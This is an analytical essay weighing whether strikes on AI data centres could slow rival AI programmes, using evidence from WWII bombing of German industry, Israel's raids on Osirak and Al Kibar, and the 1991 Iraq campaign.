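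### What an attack does to the owner's resolve

An attack may also make the owner more determined. Private companies run American AI development, and Delaney expects the US government to take a more active role if China starts attacking them. Advocates of confrontation could gain influence, because a negotiated slowdown would look like surrender. A government that sees itself at war can order a replacement for a lost cluster without having to persuade investors to pay for it, as a company must. Iraq expanded its secret nuclear work after Israel's 1981 raid, and sceptics fear a similar reaction.

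Rehman and his colleagues at RAND also argue that a state that badly wants superintelligence may as well defy the threat of strikes. Obeying would mean giving up the project anyway, so if the state defies the threat and its rivals strike, its only extra loss is what it spent in the meantime.

Abecassis reports indirect evidence from war games in which players act as the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects carried on more slowly. He had not seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even air strikes stopped AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and a game's results depend heavily on its designers' assumptions. He also notes that Stuxnet, the MAIM camp's model for covert sabotage, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

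Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state that defies the threat must spend heavily to protect its sites, which leaves less for research. They think the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. A government that refused to negotiate and fortified its sites would also reveal its intentions, and others could then consider stronger measures. They do not believe that a state which expected all this would continue regardless.

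Their view has some merit. MIRI's essay concedes that cautious leaders may hold back from a project they expect to lose, even if the gamble looks favourable on paper. Lonergan, who is otherwise doubtful, thinks a credible threat to data centres, their energy supply or their access to chips might influence a rival's choices. But defending interference because it slows a determined rival means accepting that it may only buy time. The cost of protection may not keep slowing the rival either, because a site that was expensive to harden is already harder to hit the next time.

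American security specialists are already recommending ways to make such attacks harder. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of critical AI assets as the top priority. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient American AI industry. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the parts of those programmes be concealed, dispersed and defended in case the promise fails. MAIM depends on data centres staying exposed, so a threat of sabotage can achieve less as governments follow this advice.

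### The questions that evidence can settle

The question of how much risk a frightened government would accept cannot be settled by any record of past bombing, because it is a judgement about people. The two camps also disagree about factual questions, on which there is at least some evidence.

| Question | Would favour supporters of strikes | Would favour sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Can bombing outpace dispersal and repair? | Production falls and stays down while the attacks continue | Production recovers or grows under attack |
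| Does the loss of a single vital plant end a programme? | The owner gives up or cannot rebuild | The owner starts again, perhaps by another route |
| Can bombers destroy a programme that intelligence knows only in part? | The sites they miss turn out to be minor | Inspectors later find major sites that nobody bombed |
| What happens if strikes bring inspections to an end? | The attacker can still account for what survived | Nobody can say how much survived or where it is |
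| How vulnerable is a data centre to physical attack? | A strike stops its work for many months | The work resumes or moves elsewhere within weeks |
| Can outsiders detect a hidden AI data centre? | They find it and learn its purpose before training ends | It passes for something else until training ends |
| Can developers train an advanced model across many sites? | Slow links between sites make this impractical | Many modest sites can do the job at a bearable cost |
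| How quickly can the owner replace lost chips and chip factories? | More slowly than the attacker can find and hit the replacements | Faster than the attacker can strike again |

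## Whether bombing outpaces dispersal and repair: Germany, 1943–1945

For two years American and British bombers tried to cripple Germany's war industries while German managers repaired, moved and hid them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which had posts for about 1,150 people, documented the outcome unusually well. Its staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants and towns, collected production records and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders, so they could compare what the attackers had believed with what the factories had made.

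The evidence is weakened by gaps and unreliable testimony. Investigators could not visit targets in Soviet hands, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) says that German aircraft officials spent much of their questioning blaming someone else. The Survey's members also drew different lessons. Its summary report calls Allied air power decisive in Western Europe, but the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of its directors, later wrote in Outlook India that attacks on ball-bearing and aircraft plants had been "sadly useless". The two judgements are compatible because results differed greatly between industries.

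### Ball bearings

American planners thought ball bearings, which let the moving parts of engines, vehicles and guns turn smoothly, were a bottleneck. About half of Germany's output came from plants in and around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked these plants, and 36 were lost. Output in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. A week after the raid, according to the news report *Damage To German Industrial Centres*, American headquarters announced that photographs showed more damage than it had first estimated.

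The bombers returned to Schweinfurt on 14 October, without fighter escort for the last part of the route. German fighters and anti-aircraft guns destroyed 62 of the 228 bombers and damaged another 138. At that rate, a force without replacements would fall to a fifth of its strength after five missions. The Americans suspended unescorted raids deep into Germany and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

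Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, called a meeting the next morning and demanded to know why nobody had dispersed the bearing industry. Officials had drawn up a plan a year earlier but never used it. A special commissioner seized all the bearings held by makers, dealers and large users, and found far more than anyone had expected. Designers realised that some bearings were unnecessary and removed up to 80 per cent of those in airframes, though hardly any in engines. Most of the machine tools had survived under the wrecked roofs, so the industry could move them to new sites.

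According to the Survey's aircraft report, production was almost back to normal within three months. The summary report, which also covers later raids, dates the recovery to the autumn of 1944 and finds no measurable effect on essential war production. The raids may still have come close to disrupting it, since some factories were sending motorcycle couriers to Schweinfurt to fetch bearings by the case. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, claimed in his memoirs that prompt repeat attacks would have brought arms production to a standstill within months. Nobody can test that claim, but it points to the attackers' main problem, which was that they could not sustain repeat attacks.

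### Aircraft factories

The aircraft industry was a harder target from the start. Its planners had spread it across Germany in the 1930s, divided each plant among separate buildings, and usually arranged two sources for each part. It also had at least twice the capacity it needed, because most factories worked a single shift until 1944.

In the last week of February 1944, American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants. They now had long-range fighters to escort them all the way, and in the following weeks they hit every plant they knew of. German officials estimated that the damage deprived the fighter factories of half their planned output for about two and a half months, according to *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946) by Horace Gilbert, a business economist who had worked on the Survey's aircraft report. But production of single-engine fighters rose by 30 per cent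 in March and had trebled by September. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942.

Part of this increase had been in preparation for six to nine months. The rest came from an emergency body, the Fighter Staff, which added shifts, cut the number of models and used up stocks of parts. It also split 27 main plants among about 300 small ones, and 51 engine plants among 249. Allied intelligence lost track of many of these plants. Photo interpreters noticed that German pilots were using a motorway as a runway, but never found the wooden assembly sheds in the forest nearby. The official Allied estimate of German aircraft production in 1944 was 22,440, little more than half the true figure.

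Dispersal still reduced output. German factories built 53,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. The Survey's aircraft report estimates that they might have built about 18,000 more without the bombing, which means Germany lost about a quarter of its potential production. The report attributes roughly half the loss to damaged plants and half to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. Skilled managers had to cover many more sites, production runs became shorter, and design changes became almost impossible to coordinate. One official thought the scattered industry needed 20 per cent more people for work such as transport and inspection. By 1944 the industry was less than half as efficient as the American industry.

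The figure of 18,000 is much less certain than the production totals because it depends on an estimate of what Germany would have produced without the bombing. The report also judges that the industry would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had stayed put, which would mean that dispersal was worthwhile.

The additional aircraft helped Germany surprisingly little. American escort fighters had killed many of its experienced pilots by the spring of 1944, and fuel soon ran short. Most of the new fighters did not appear in combat, and the Survey never established what happened to them.

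### Synthetic oil

Germany had little crude oil and made much of its fuel from coal. Thirteen synthetic plants produced all its aviation petrol, apart from a small amount from three newer ones. The plants were huge networks of pipes and pressure vessels that were hard to divide or move. American bombers struck them on 12 and 28 May 1944 and began the main campaign after the Normandy landings in June. Even then, most heavy-bomber operations that summer supported the armies in France rather than attacking oil, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history.

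The synthetic plants' fuel output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September, then recovered slightly in November and December. The largest plant, Leuna, shows how the contest between bombers and repair crews developed.

| Attacks on Leuna | What followed |
|---|---|
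| 12 May 1944 | Partly working again after about ten days |
| 28 May | Partly working from 3 June; 75% of capacity by early July |
| 7 July | Restarted after two days; 53% by 19 July |
| 20 July | Restarted after three days; 35% by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five more up to 7 October | Closed until 14 October |
| 2 November (a small raid) | 28% by 20 November |
| Six more in November and December, mostly ineffective because of bad weather | 15% in January, and about that until nearly the end of the war |

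At first, repairs outpaced the bombing at Leuna, where several thousand workers could restart the plant within days. But the plant then needed weeks to approach full output, and the raids began to come too often to allow that. Accumulated damage also slowed recovery. Leuna reached 75 per cent of capacity about five weeks after restarting in June, but only 28 per cent about five weeks after restarting in October, despite just one small raid in between. Its output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

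This took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, more than the Allies dropped in the whole campaign against Schweinfurt. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* counts 651 attacks on oil targets in all and estimates that only about 15 per cent of the bombs hit their targets. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 workers to repair the plants, disperse them and build new ones underground, but the dispersal and underground building were unfinished when the war ended.

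From May 1944, the German armed forces used fuel faster than industry could make it, and their reserves were almost gone six months later. The air force cut pilot training further. The 1,200 tanks that the army had massed to stop the Soviet advance at the Vistula had no petrol, and Soviet forces overran them in early 1945. The oil plants also supplied most of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which is essential for explosives, so munitions makers began filling shells partly with rock salt.

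Germany's fuel shortage came partly from bombing and partly from the Soviet occupation of Romania, its main foreign oil supplier, in August 1944. The bombing campaign was not an obvious choice beforehand. Arthur Harris, who commanded the British bombers, had opposed giving oil the highest priority. Fandom's *Oil campaign of World War II* quotes his later verdict that the campaign was "a complete success", though he still thought the planners had been lucky that an unlikely plan worked.

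### The V-weapons

Germany's V-1 was a pilotless flying bomb and its V-2 a long-range rocket. British bombers attacked the research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, on the night of 17 August 1943. The Survey's summary report calls the attacks there ineffective because production had already moved elsewhere. But the aircraft report places the order to move underground after the raid, so the raid probably caused the move. Historians mostly estimate that the raid delayed the V-2 by one to two months.

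Germany moved V-2 production, and later some V-1 assembly, to Mittelwerk, a factory in tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp dug out the tunnels and worked in them, and about a third of the camp's roughly 60,000 prisoners died. Bombing did not stop the factory, which still assembled about 2,200 V-1s in March 1945. Total V-1 output peaked at about 3,000 a month, half the original target, mainly because the programme received too little sheet steel.

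The launch sites in northern France were easier to find and hit. Heavy bombing began in December 1943, the month Germany had planned to open fire on London, and neutralised all of the nearly 100 sites then under construction. By one estimate, these sites could together have launched more than 1,000 V-1s in 24 hours. The Germans abandoned them and built simpler ones, from which they fired the first V-1s in June 1944. Technical and production problems also delayed the offensive, so historians attribute only part of the delay to the bombing, usually a few months. The bombing therefore weakened the offensive but did not prevent it, and close to 6,000 V-1s landed in Britain. Crews launched the V-2 from mobile equipment, so bombers had no comparable launch sites to attack.

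### The heavy-water plant at Vemork

German reactor research depended on a single building at Vemork, in occupied Norway, the only plant in Europe that made heavy water in quantity. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen. German physicists wanted it as a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons in a reactor so that they split uranium more readily.

Norwegian commandos trained in Britain entered the plant on the night of 27 February 1943 and blew up the production cells, destroying about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The plant was working again within months. On 16 November more than 140 American bombers attacked it, killing about 20 Norwegian civilians. The cells were in a basement and most survived, but the bombs damaged the power supply and other parts of the works, and the Germans decided to give up production and take the remaining stock to Germany. On 20 February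 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the stock across Lake Tinn, killing 18 people.

How much this mattered is disputed. Kurt Diebner, who led one of the German reactor groups, said after the war that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never had a working reactor. In the final experiment, at Haigerloch in early 1945, his colleagues had only about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water and did not achieve a self-sustaining reaction. Sceptics reply that the German army had decided by early 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and had cut the project back to research. Even with a reactor, Germany would have lacked the reprocessing plant needed to make a plutonium bomb.

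German physicists had also made themselves more dependent on heavy water than necessary by rejecting graphite after misleading measurements. Pure graphite works as a moderator, and American reactors used it. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the attacks delayed a German reactor, but weak evidence that they prevented a German bomb.

### When dispersal and repair succeed

| Target | Concentration before the main attacks | Stocks and spare capacity | Could it move? | Result |
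|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings | Half of output from one town | Large | Yes | Output recovered |
| Aircraft | 27 main plants | At least twice the plant needed | Yes, to about 300 sites | Output rose, at a high cost in efficiency |
| Synthetic oil | 13 main plants | Small | Hardly | Output down 95% in four months |
| V-1 launch sites | Nearly 100 | Not a limiting factor | Replaced by simpler sites | Attacks delayed and weakened |
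| Heavy water | One plant | Small | Not in time | Production ended; most of the stock lost |

The industries that survived could run for a while on their stocks, manage with less of the product, and work in small units, but the oil industry could do none of these. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the attackers had many more bombers in 1944 than in 1943, and the Survey warns that a target which withstood the earlier raids might have collapsed under the later ones. But the Allies attacked tank and truck production in the same months of 1944, and those results also differed greatly. Tank makers had expanded and dispersed their production, and output reached its wartime peak in December. Most trucks came from three plants. A single raid in August permanently shut down one of them, Opel's at Brandenburg, and by December truck output had fallen to about 35 per cent of its level in the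 first half of the year.

Attackers do not always recognise a bottleneck. The Allies overrated ball bearings, and they never made electricity a priority because they believed the German grid could reroute power around any damage. The Survey found that it could not, and that German officials had feared the Allies would notice.

Repeated attack also required control of the air, which the Allies lacked over Schweinfurt in 1943 and had over Leuna by July 1944. During the war in Europe the two air forces lost nearly 160,000 men and more than 40,000 aircraft, and bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* puts the cost of America's heavy bombers alone at $9.2 billion, 5 per cent of all US spending on armaments in the war. Because this was an all-out war that invading armies finished, it provides little evidence on whether a government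 could keep up the same pressure through limited strikes on a nuclear power.

Dispersal made production depend on transport between scattered workshops. From September 1944 the Allies bombed German railways and canals heavily. Weekly freight-car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August to 214,000 by early March 1945, and the small aircraft plants could no longer get parts to assembly sites. Moving underground did not solve this. Daimler-Benz managers who had put engine production into a gypsum mine concluded that such a plant was hopeless without its own power, water, foundry and transport. By Messerschmitt's figures, one unfinished underground plant also cost about 13 times as much per square foot of usable production space as a factory in the woods.

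The Survey's summary report calls the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. Gilbert thought it less effective, pointing out that Germany still moved more than a thousand trains through badly bombed rail yards for its Ardennes offensive in December 1944. The historian Adam Tooze argues that British raids on the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel, had already stopped the growth of arms production in 1943. The Survey puts the loss of Ruhr steel in that campaign at only about 10 per cent. If Tooze is right, rising output in 1944 hides some of what bombing had already achieved.

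A very large data centre looks more like the Leuna fuel plant than like an aircraft workshop, since it is fixed, conspicuous and hard to divide. But a developer with compute at many sites can move its most important work to whichever sites survive, as aircraft makers did. Germany could not do this with fuel once bombers had hit all the plants. Spare capacity matters as much here as it did in Germany. A programme that uses half its compute to serve users can switch those chips to research, much as German factories added a second shift. If its chips are already fully committed, it depends on new ones from a handful of advanced factories, which may be a tighter bottleneck than any data centre. Dispersed training also needs network links, as the aircraft workshops needed railways, and it loses some efficiency even when nobody attacks those links.

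## Whether destroying one plant ends a programme: Iraq 1981, Syria 2007

Crippling Germany's synthetic fuel industry took hundreds of air attacks, but Israel has twice destroyed a nuclear reactor in a single raid, in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Neither country rebuilt its reactor, and Syria is not known to have tried. After the 1981 raid, Iraq started a larger, secret programme to make a bomb from enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid slowed or sped up Iraq's progress towards a bomb.

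### What the Osirak reactor could produce

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor, which the French called Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly that the purchase, whatever its declared purpose, was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

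Osirak could have made plutonium if its operators had put extra uranium in or around the core. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), collected estimates of how much plutonium it could have made. The last column below shows five kilograms, the amount that the most advanced bomb design requires, divided by each estimate. A first Iraqi bomb would probably have needed more.

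| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Shortest time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg | Under 3 months |

All these figures assume that nobody interfered. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, was even more doubtful. Shortly after the raid, it estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection.

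Plutonium production would also have been hard to hide. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors would have visited once or twice a month, and cameras would probably have monitored the reactor pool between visits. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the operators would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. The reactor would have used much more fuel than research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries.

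Defenders of the raid trusted these safeguards less. Iraq kept inspectors out for several months in 1980, saying that an Iranian air raid had made the building unsafe, and wartime blackouts could have made the cameras useless. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout those months, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. But the contract guaranteed French access only until 1989. After that, Iraq might have been able to run the reactor alone, though it would still have needed fuel from abroad.

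France had taken secret measures to prevent an Iraqi weapons programme, but according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, it is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis.

Iraq would also have needed to separate the plutonium from the irradiated uranium. In *The Osirak fallacy* (2006), Betts calls the destruction of the reactor "practically superfluous" because Iraq had made no move to build a reprocessing plant. This is somewhat overstated, since Italy had supplied hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians could have separated some plutonium.

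The reactor's fuel offered a more direct route to a bomb. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 per cent. This was less than Iraqi designers later planned to use in one bomb. France wanted to replace it with a new fuel enriched to only 7 per cent, which cannot serve as the core of a weapon, but Iraq at first refused.

### The raid of 7 June 1981

Israeli diplomats had already pressed France and the United States to halt the project, and in April 1979 Israeli agents used explosives to damage the reactor core at a French port before it could be shipped. Iranian jets attacked the site in September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq War, but did little damage.

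On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s flew across Jordanian and Saudi airspace and destroyed Iraq's unfinished reactor in less than two minutes. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025), reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. All the Israeli pilots returned. One of them, Amos Yadlin, later headed Israeli military intelligence. He argues in *The Begin Doctrine* (Institute for National Security Studies, 2018) that a state can attack a reactor only before it starts running, when the attack is easiest to carry out and hardest to justify.

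The bombs wrecked the main reactor, Osirak, and the experimental hall beneath it. Iraq kept the French uranium and its scientists, and it later planned to build a secret reactor with heat exchangers, pumps and generators salvaged from the ruin. But it could not replace Osirak, because France declined to rebuild it even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay.

### How Iraq responded

Ten weeks after the raid, the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the attack had temporarily set Iraq back by limiting its access to material and technical help. The branch also warned that the raid might have made Iraq more interested in nuclear weapons (quoted in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear*, The Independent, 2021). Its assessment is useful evidence because the analysts wrote it before anyone knew the outcome.

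In September 1981 Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak lay in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere. Soviet KGB officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their industrial sites.

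Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, about 17 times as many, and from $400 million to $10 billion, 25 times as much. These figures have no dates, so they may compare an early budget with the total for a decade. They also come partly from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist. Saddam's son-in-law, himself a defector, called Hamza a professional liar. Other accounts suggest smaller but still large increases. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold rise in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear centre. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by Hasan (2012) in *Iran Watch*, put the later workforce at 5,000.

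*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) makes the most detailed case that the raid provoked Iraq, drawing on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists from the programme. It describes the Iraqi effort before 1981 as "both directionless and disorganized". In an earlier article, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer wrote that Iraq then had no organisation, staff or funding dedicated to acquiring a weapon. Her policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011), adds that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a bigger reactor outside international safeguards, and did not intend to make bomb material there.

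Her account differs from Reiter's on one point. Reiter, citing Hamza, says that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon as early as December 1979. But in both accounts, Saddam committed much more to the project after the raid.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, also traced the secret enrichment programme to the loss of Osirak and Iraq's failure to replace it. But its report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), says this pushed Iraq into more clandestine enrichment "by the mid-1980s". Saddam may have made his decision within months, but the work evidently took longer to gather pace.

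### The defence of the raid

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, or when an American-led coalition attacked it in January 1991. Supporters of Israel's 1981 raid give it much of the credit. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it delayed an Iraqi bomb by up to 15 years. Ford, a US Air Force officer, estimates a delay of at least five to ten years in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005), but also thinks the raid may have strengthened Iraq's desire for a bomb.

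Reiter considers Tamsett's 2004 article the best-argued defence of the 1981 strike. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, where it never overcame problems of supply, science and engineering. Later events partly support him. Iraq began planning a secret plutonium reactor in 1985 but dropped it around 1988 after only theoretical studies. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, although inspectors later found a much larger enrichment effort than Western intelligence had suspected. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was the harder and slower route and calls the programme grossly inefficient.

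Reiter replies that Tamsett greatly overestimates how much plutonium Osirak could have made. He also doubts that the raid cut Iraq off from foreign suppliers, since Iraq obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany during the 1980s. By 1991, Iraqi scientists had still not solved several problems of bomb design that would also have delayed a plutonium bomb. Reiter therefore thinks Iraq would probably have had no weapon by then even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

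Given this last argument, the absence of a bomb in 1991 is hard to treat as proof that the raid worked. The raid could still have delayed a bomb after 1991. Even if Iraq needed several more years to design a weapon, it might have had one sooner with Osirak than without it.

Yadlin defends the raid for the time it gained, whatever the quality of the reactor. He accepts that destroying a reactor delays a determined government by only a few years, and that an attack may spur it on. But other events can end the programme during the delay. Saddam invaded Kuwait, and the war that followed ended his nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. On this view, the raid was worthwhile if it kept Iraq from a bomb until then.

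Israeli planners in 1981 could not have counted on Saddam invading Kuwait before he had a nuclear weapon. Betts thinks that if Saddam had waited another year, he might have had one. A government that attacks to gain time therefore needs some idea of how it will use that time.

### The dates that nobody can know

Measuring the delay requires two hypothetical dates: when Iraq would have had a bomb if Israel had not attacked, and when it would have had one after the raid if the 1991 war had not happened. The delay D is the second date minus the first.

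For the second date, the former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. For the first, Hamza has said that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990 without the raid. Together these give

D = 1995 − 1990 = 5 years

Suppose instead that an unprovoked Iraq would have drifted until 1986 and then taken the same 14 years that Albright's estimate implies for the programme of 1981. It would have had its bomb in 2000, and

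D = 1995 − 2000 = −5 years

In that case the raid brought an Iraqi bomb five years closer. The year 1986 is only an illustration, but no record can rule it out, because nobody knows what Saddam would have done without the raid.

Supporters of the raid therefore have to show that Saddam would have made a serious attempt at a bomb anyway, and that Osirak would have helped him. The reactor could have produced plutonium if the French and the IAEA failed to stop it, or trained the people who would later build a secret reactor. Critics have to show that safeguards would have held, including after 1989, and that Saddam would not have started an equally large secret programme for other reasons. Those reasons included the war with Iran, which had begun before the raid, and his fear of Israel's nuclear arsenal. Reiter grants that successful inspections might eventually have driven Iraq to secret work,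 but he expects this would have happened later than it did.

There is good evidence that Iraq's nuclear effort grew after the 1981 raid and became harder to monitor. The evidence that Saddam would otherwise have neglected it is weaker, because he had talked of an Arab bomb since 1975. The raid probably closed off a poor route to a weapon and pushed Iraq to work much harder on another, but its effect on when Iraq could have built a bomb is uncertain.

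### The reactor at Al Kibar

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the country's east. North Korea had helped with the project, and Syria had not declared the reactor to the IAEA.

Israel and the United States had unusually good evidence of what the building was. In April 2008 American officials released photographs from inside it, which showed a reactor like the one that makes North Korea's plutonium. They said they had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no reprocessing plant. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, though Syria denied this.

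Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, had asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Bush thought the mission would be easy but feared the political reaction to an attack without warning or public justification. Israel then acted alone and kept silent for more than ten years. Yadlin believes this silence prevented a war, because Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, could deny that anything important had happened and had no need to retaliate.

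Syria bulldozed what remained of the reactor and is not known to have rebuilt it. One explanation is that Syria depended on help from North Korea, which had supplied the reactor, and both countries were under much closer scrutiny after the raid. Another is that Syria had no second route to a bomb. It had no known enrichment programme to expand, as Iraq did after 1981, and Fuhrmann describes its reactor as the one main chokepoint.

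Syria apparently did not restart its programme in the three and a half years of relative peace between the raid and the civil war that began in 2011. Dependence on a foreign supplier and the lack of an alternative explain that period better than the war does, though the war is a good explanation for the years that followed.

The record may be incomplete. Syria allowed inspectors to visit Al Kibar once, in 2008, and for years denied them access to three other sites that the IAEA thought might be connected to it. In 2025 the agency reported that it had found particles of processed uranium in samples from one of them. This suggests that the programme extended beyond the reactor, but not that Syria tried to replace the reactor.

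The raid may also have had an unforeseeable benefit. Islamic State, the jihadist group, later captured the area around Al Kibar, and Yadlin argues that the group might have obtained nuclear material if the reactor had still been there.

### Sixteen attacks, and the ones that never happened

Two cases are a small sample. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studies 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It counts any use of force by a state against facilities related to a weapons programme if the aim was to delay a bomb. It examines whether each attack delayed a bomb, and separates peacetime raids from wartime ones.

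They found that the peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful raids came well before the target was close to having a bomb, when international law offers the least justification for an attack.

The evidence is narrower than the number 16 suggests. The list includes repeated attacks on the same programmes, such as the Allied operations against Norwegian heavy water. Fuhrmann's survey has only two surprise raids outside a wider conflict, Osirak and Al Kibar, so the finding about peacetime attacks depends largely on them. Coding Osirak as a delay also means taking a side in the dispute over what Iraq would have done without the raid.

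A further problem is that governments choose which programmes to attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack if they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

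This selection can distort the results in either direction. If attackers pick the most determined enemies, their raids will look less effective than raids on an average programme would. But Fuhrmann also expects states to attack where they think they can succeed, and in 1981 and 2007 Israel faced programmes with one main target each. That makes bombing look more effective than it would be against a programme with many sites.

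Simply comparing countries whose nuclear sites were bombed with countries that were spared would be misleading, because some of the things that protected the spared countries, such as advanced programmes and strong armed forces, also made them more likely to succeed in building a bomb. Fuhrmann lists six countries whose nuclear sites a rival seriously considered attacking between the 1960s and the 1990s but spared: Israel, China, South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea. All six built nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq and Syria did not. But Israel probably had its first weapons by the time Egypt planned an attack in 1967, and India had tested a device ten years before Pakistan considered attacking. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it feared the military consequences.

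Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far a programme has advanced. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much, or struggle to find another supplier. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and has more people with an interest in doing so. She offers this as a hypothesis, and Iraq fits it only in part: its programme was young in 1981, yet the raid intensified it. Iraq had oil money, trained scientists and foreign firms willing to sell to it, while Syria had far fewer such resources.

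An AI programme would resemble Syria's if it depended on a single large cluster from a foreign supplier that refused to replace it. The leading American developers are in a much stronger position than Iraq or Syria was, because they have compute at several sites and engineers who have already trained advanced models. A developer that lost its best cluster might also put more effort into training methods that need fewer chips, much as Iraq turned to enrichment. Those methods would be harder for an outsider to detect, and the developer could keep using them after replacing its chips.

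## Whether bombers can hit what intelligence has missed: Iraq, 1991–2003

The American-led coalition that attacked Iraq in January 1991 aimed, among other things, to destroy the nuclear programme that Iraq had expanded after losing the Osirak reactor. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq for six weeks with almost complete control of the air, but they missed much of the programme because planners did not know where it was. International inspectors found and dismantled what the bombing had missed over the next few years. After the inspectors left, American intelligence made the opposite mistake of believing in weapons that no longer existed, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove them.

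### Two sites on the target list

The fullest study of the bombing is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which an independent team modelled on the earlier survey of Germany. The team had no access to Iraq's records, so it relied heavily on what inspectors found after the war.

| Date | Source of the count | Nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 1991 | American target list on the eve of the bombing | 2 |
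| 28 February 1991 | American target list at the end of the war | 8 |
| October 1991 | Inspectors in Iraq | 21 |

The first two were Al Tuwaitha, the research complex near Baghdad where Osirak had stood, and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. As the war ended, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that bombs had destroyed five of the eight sites then on its list and damaged two more. Inspectors later counted 21 sites, 13 of which had not been on the list.

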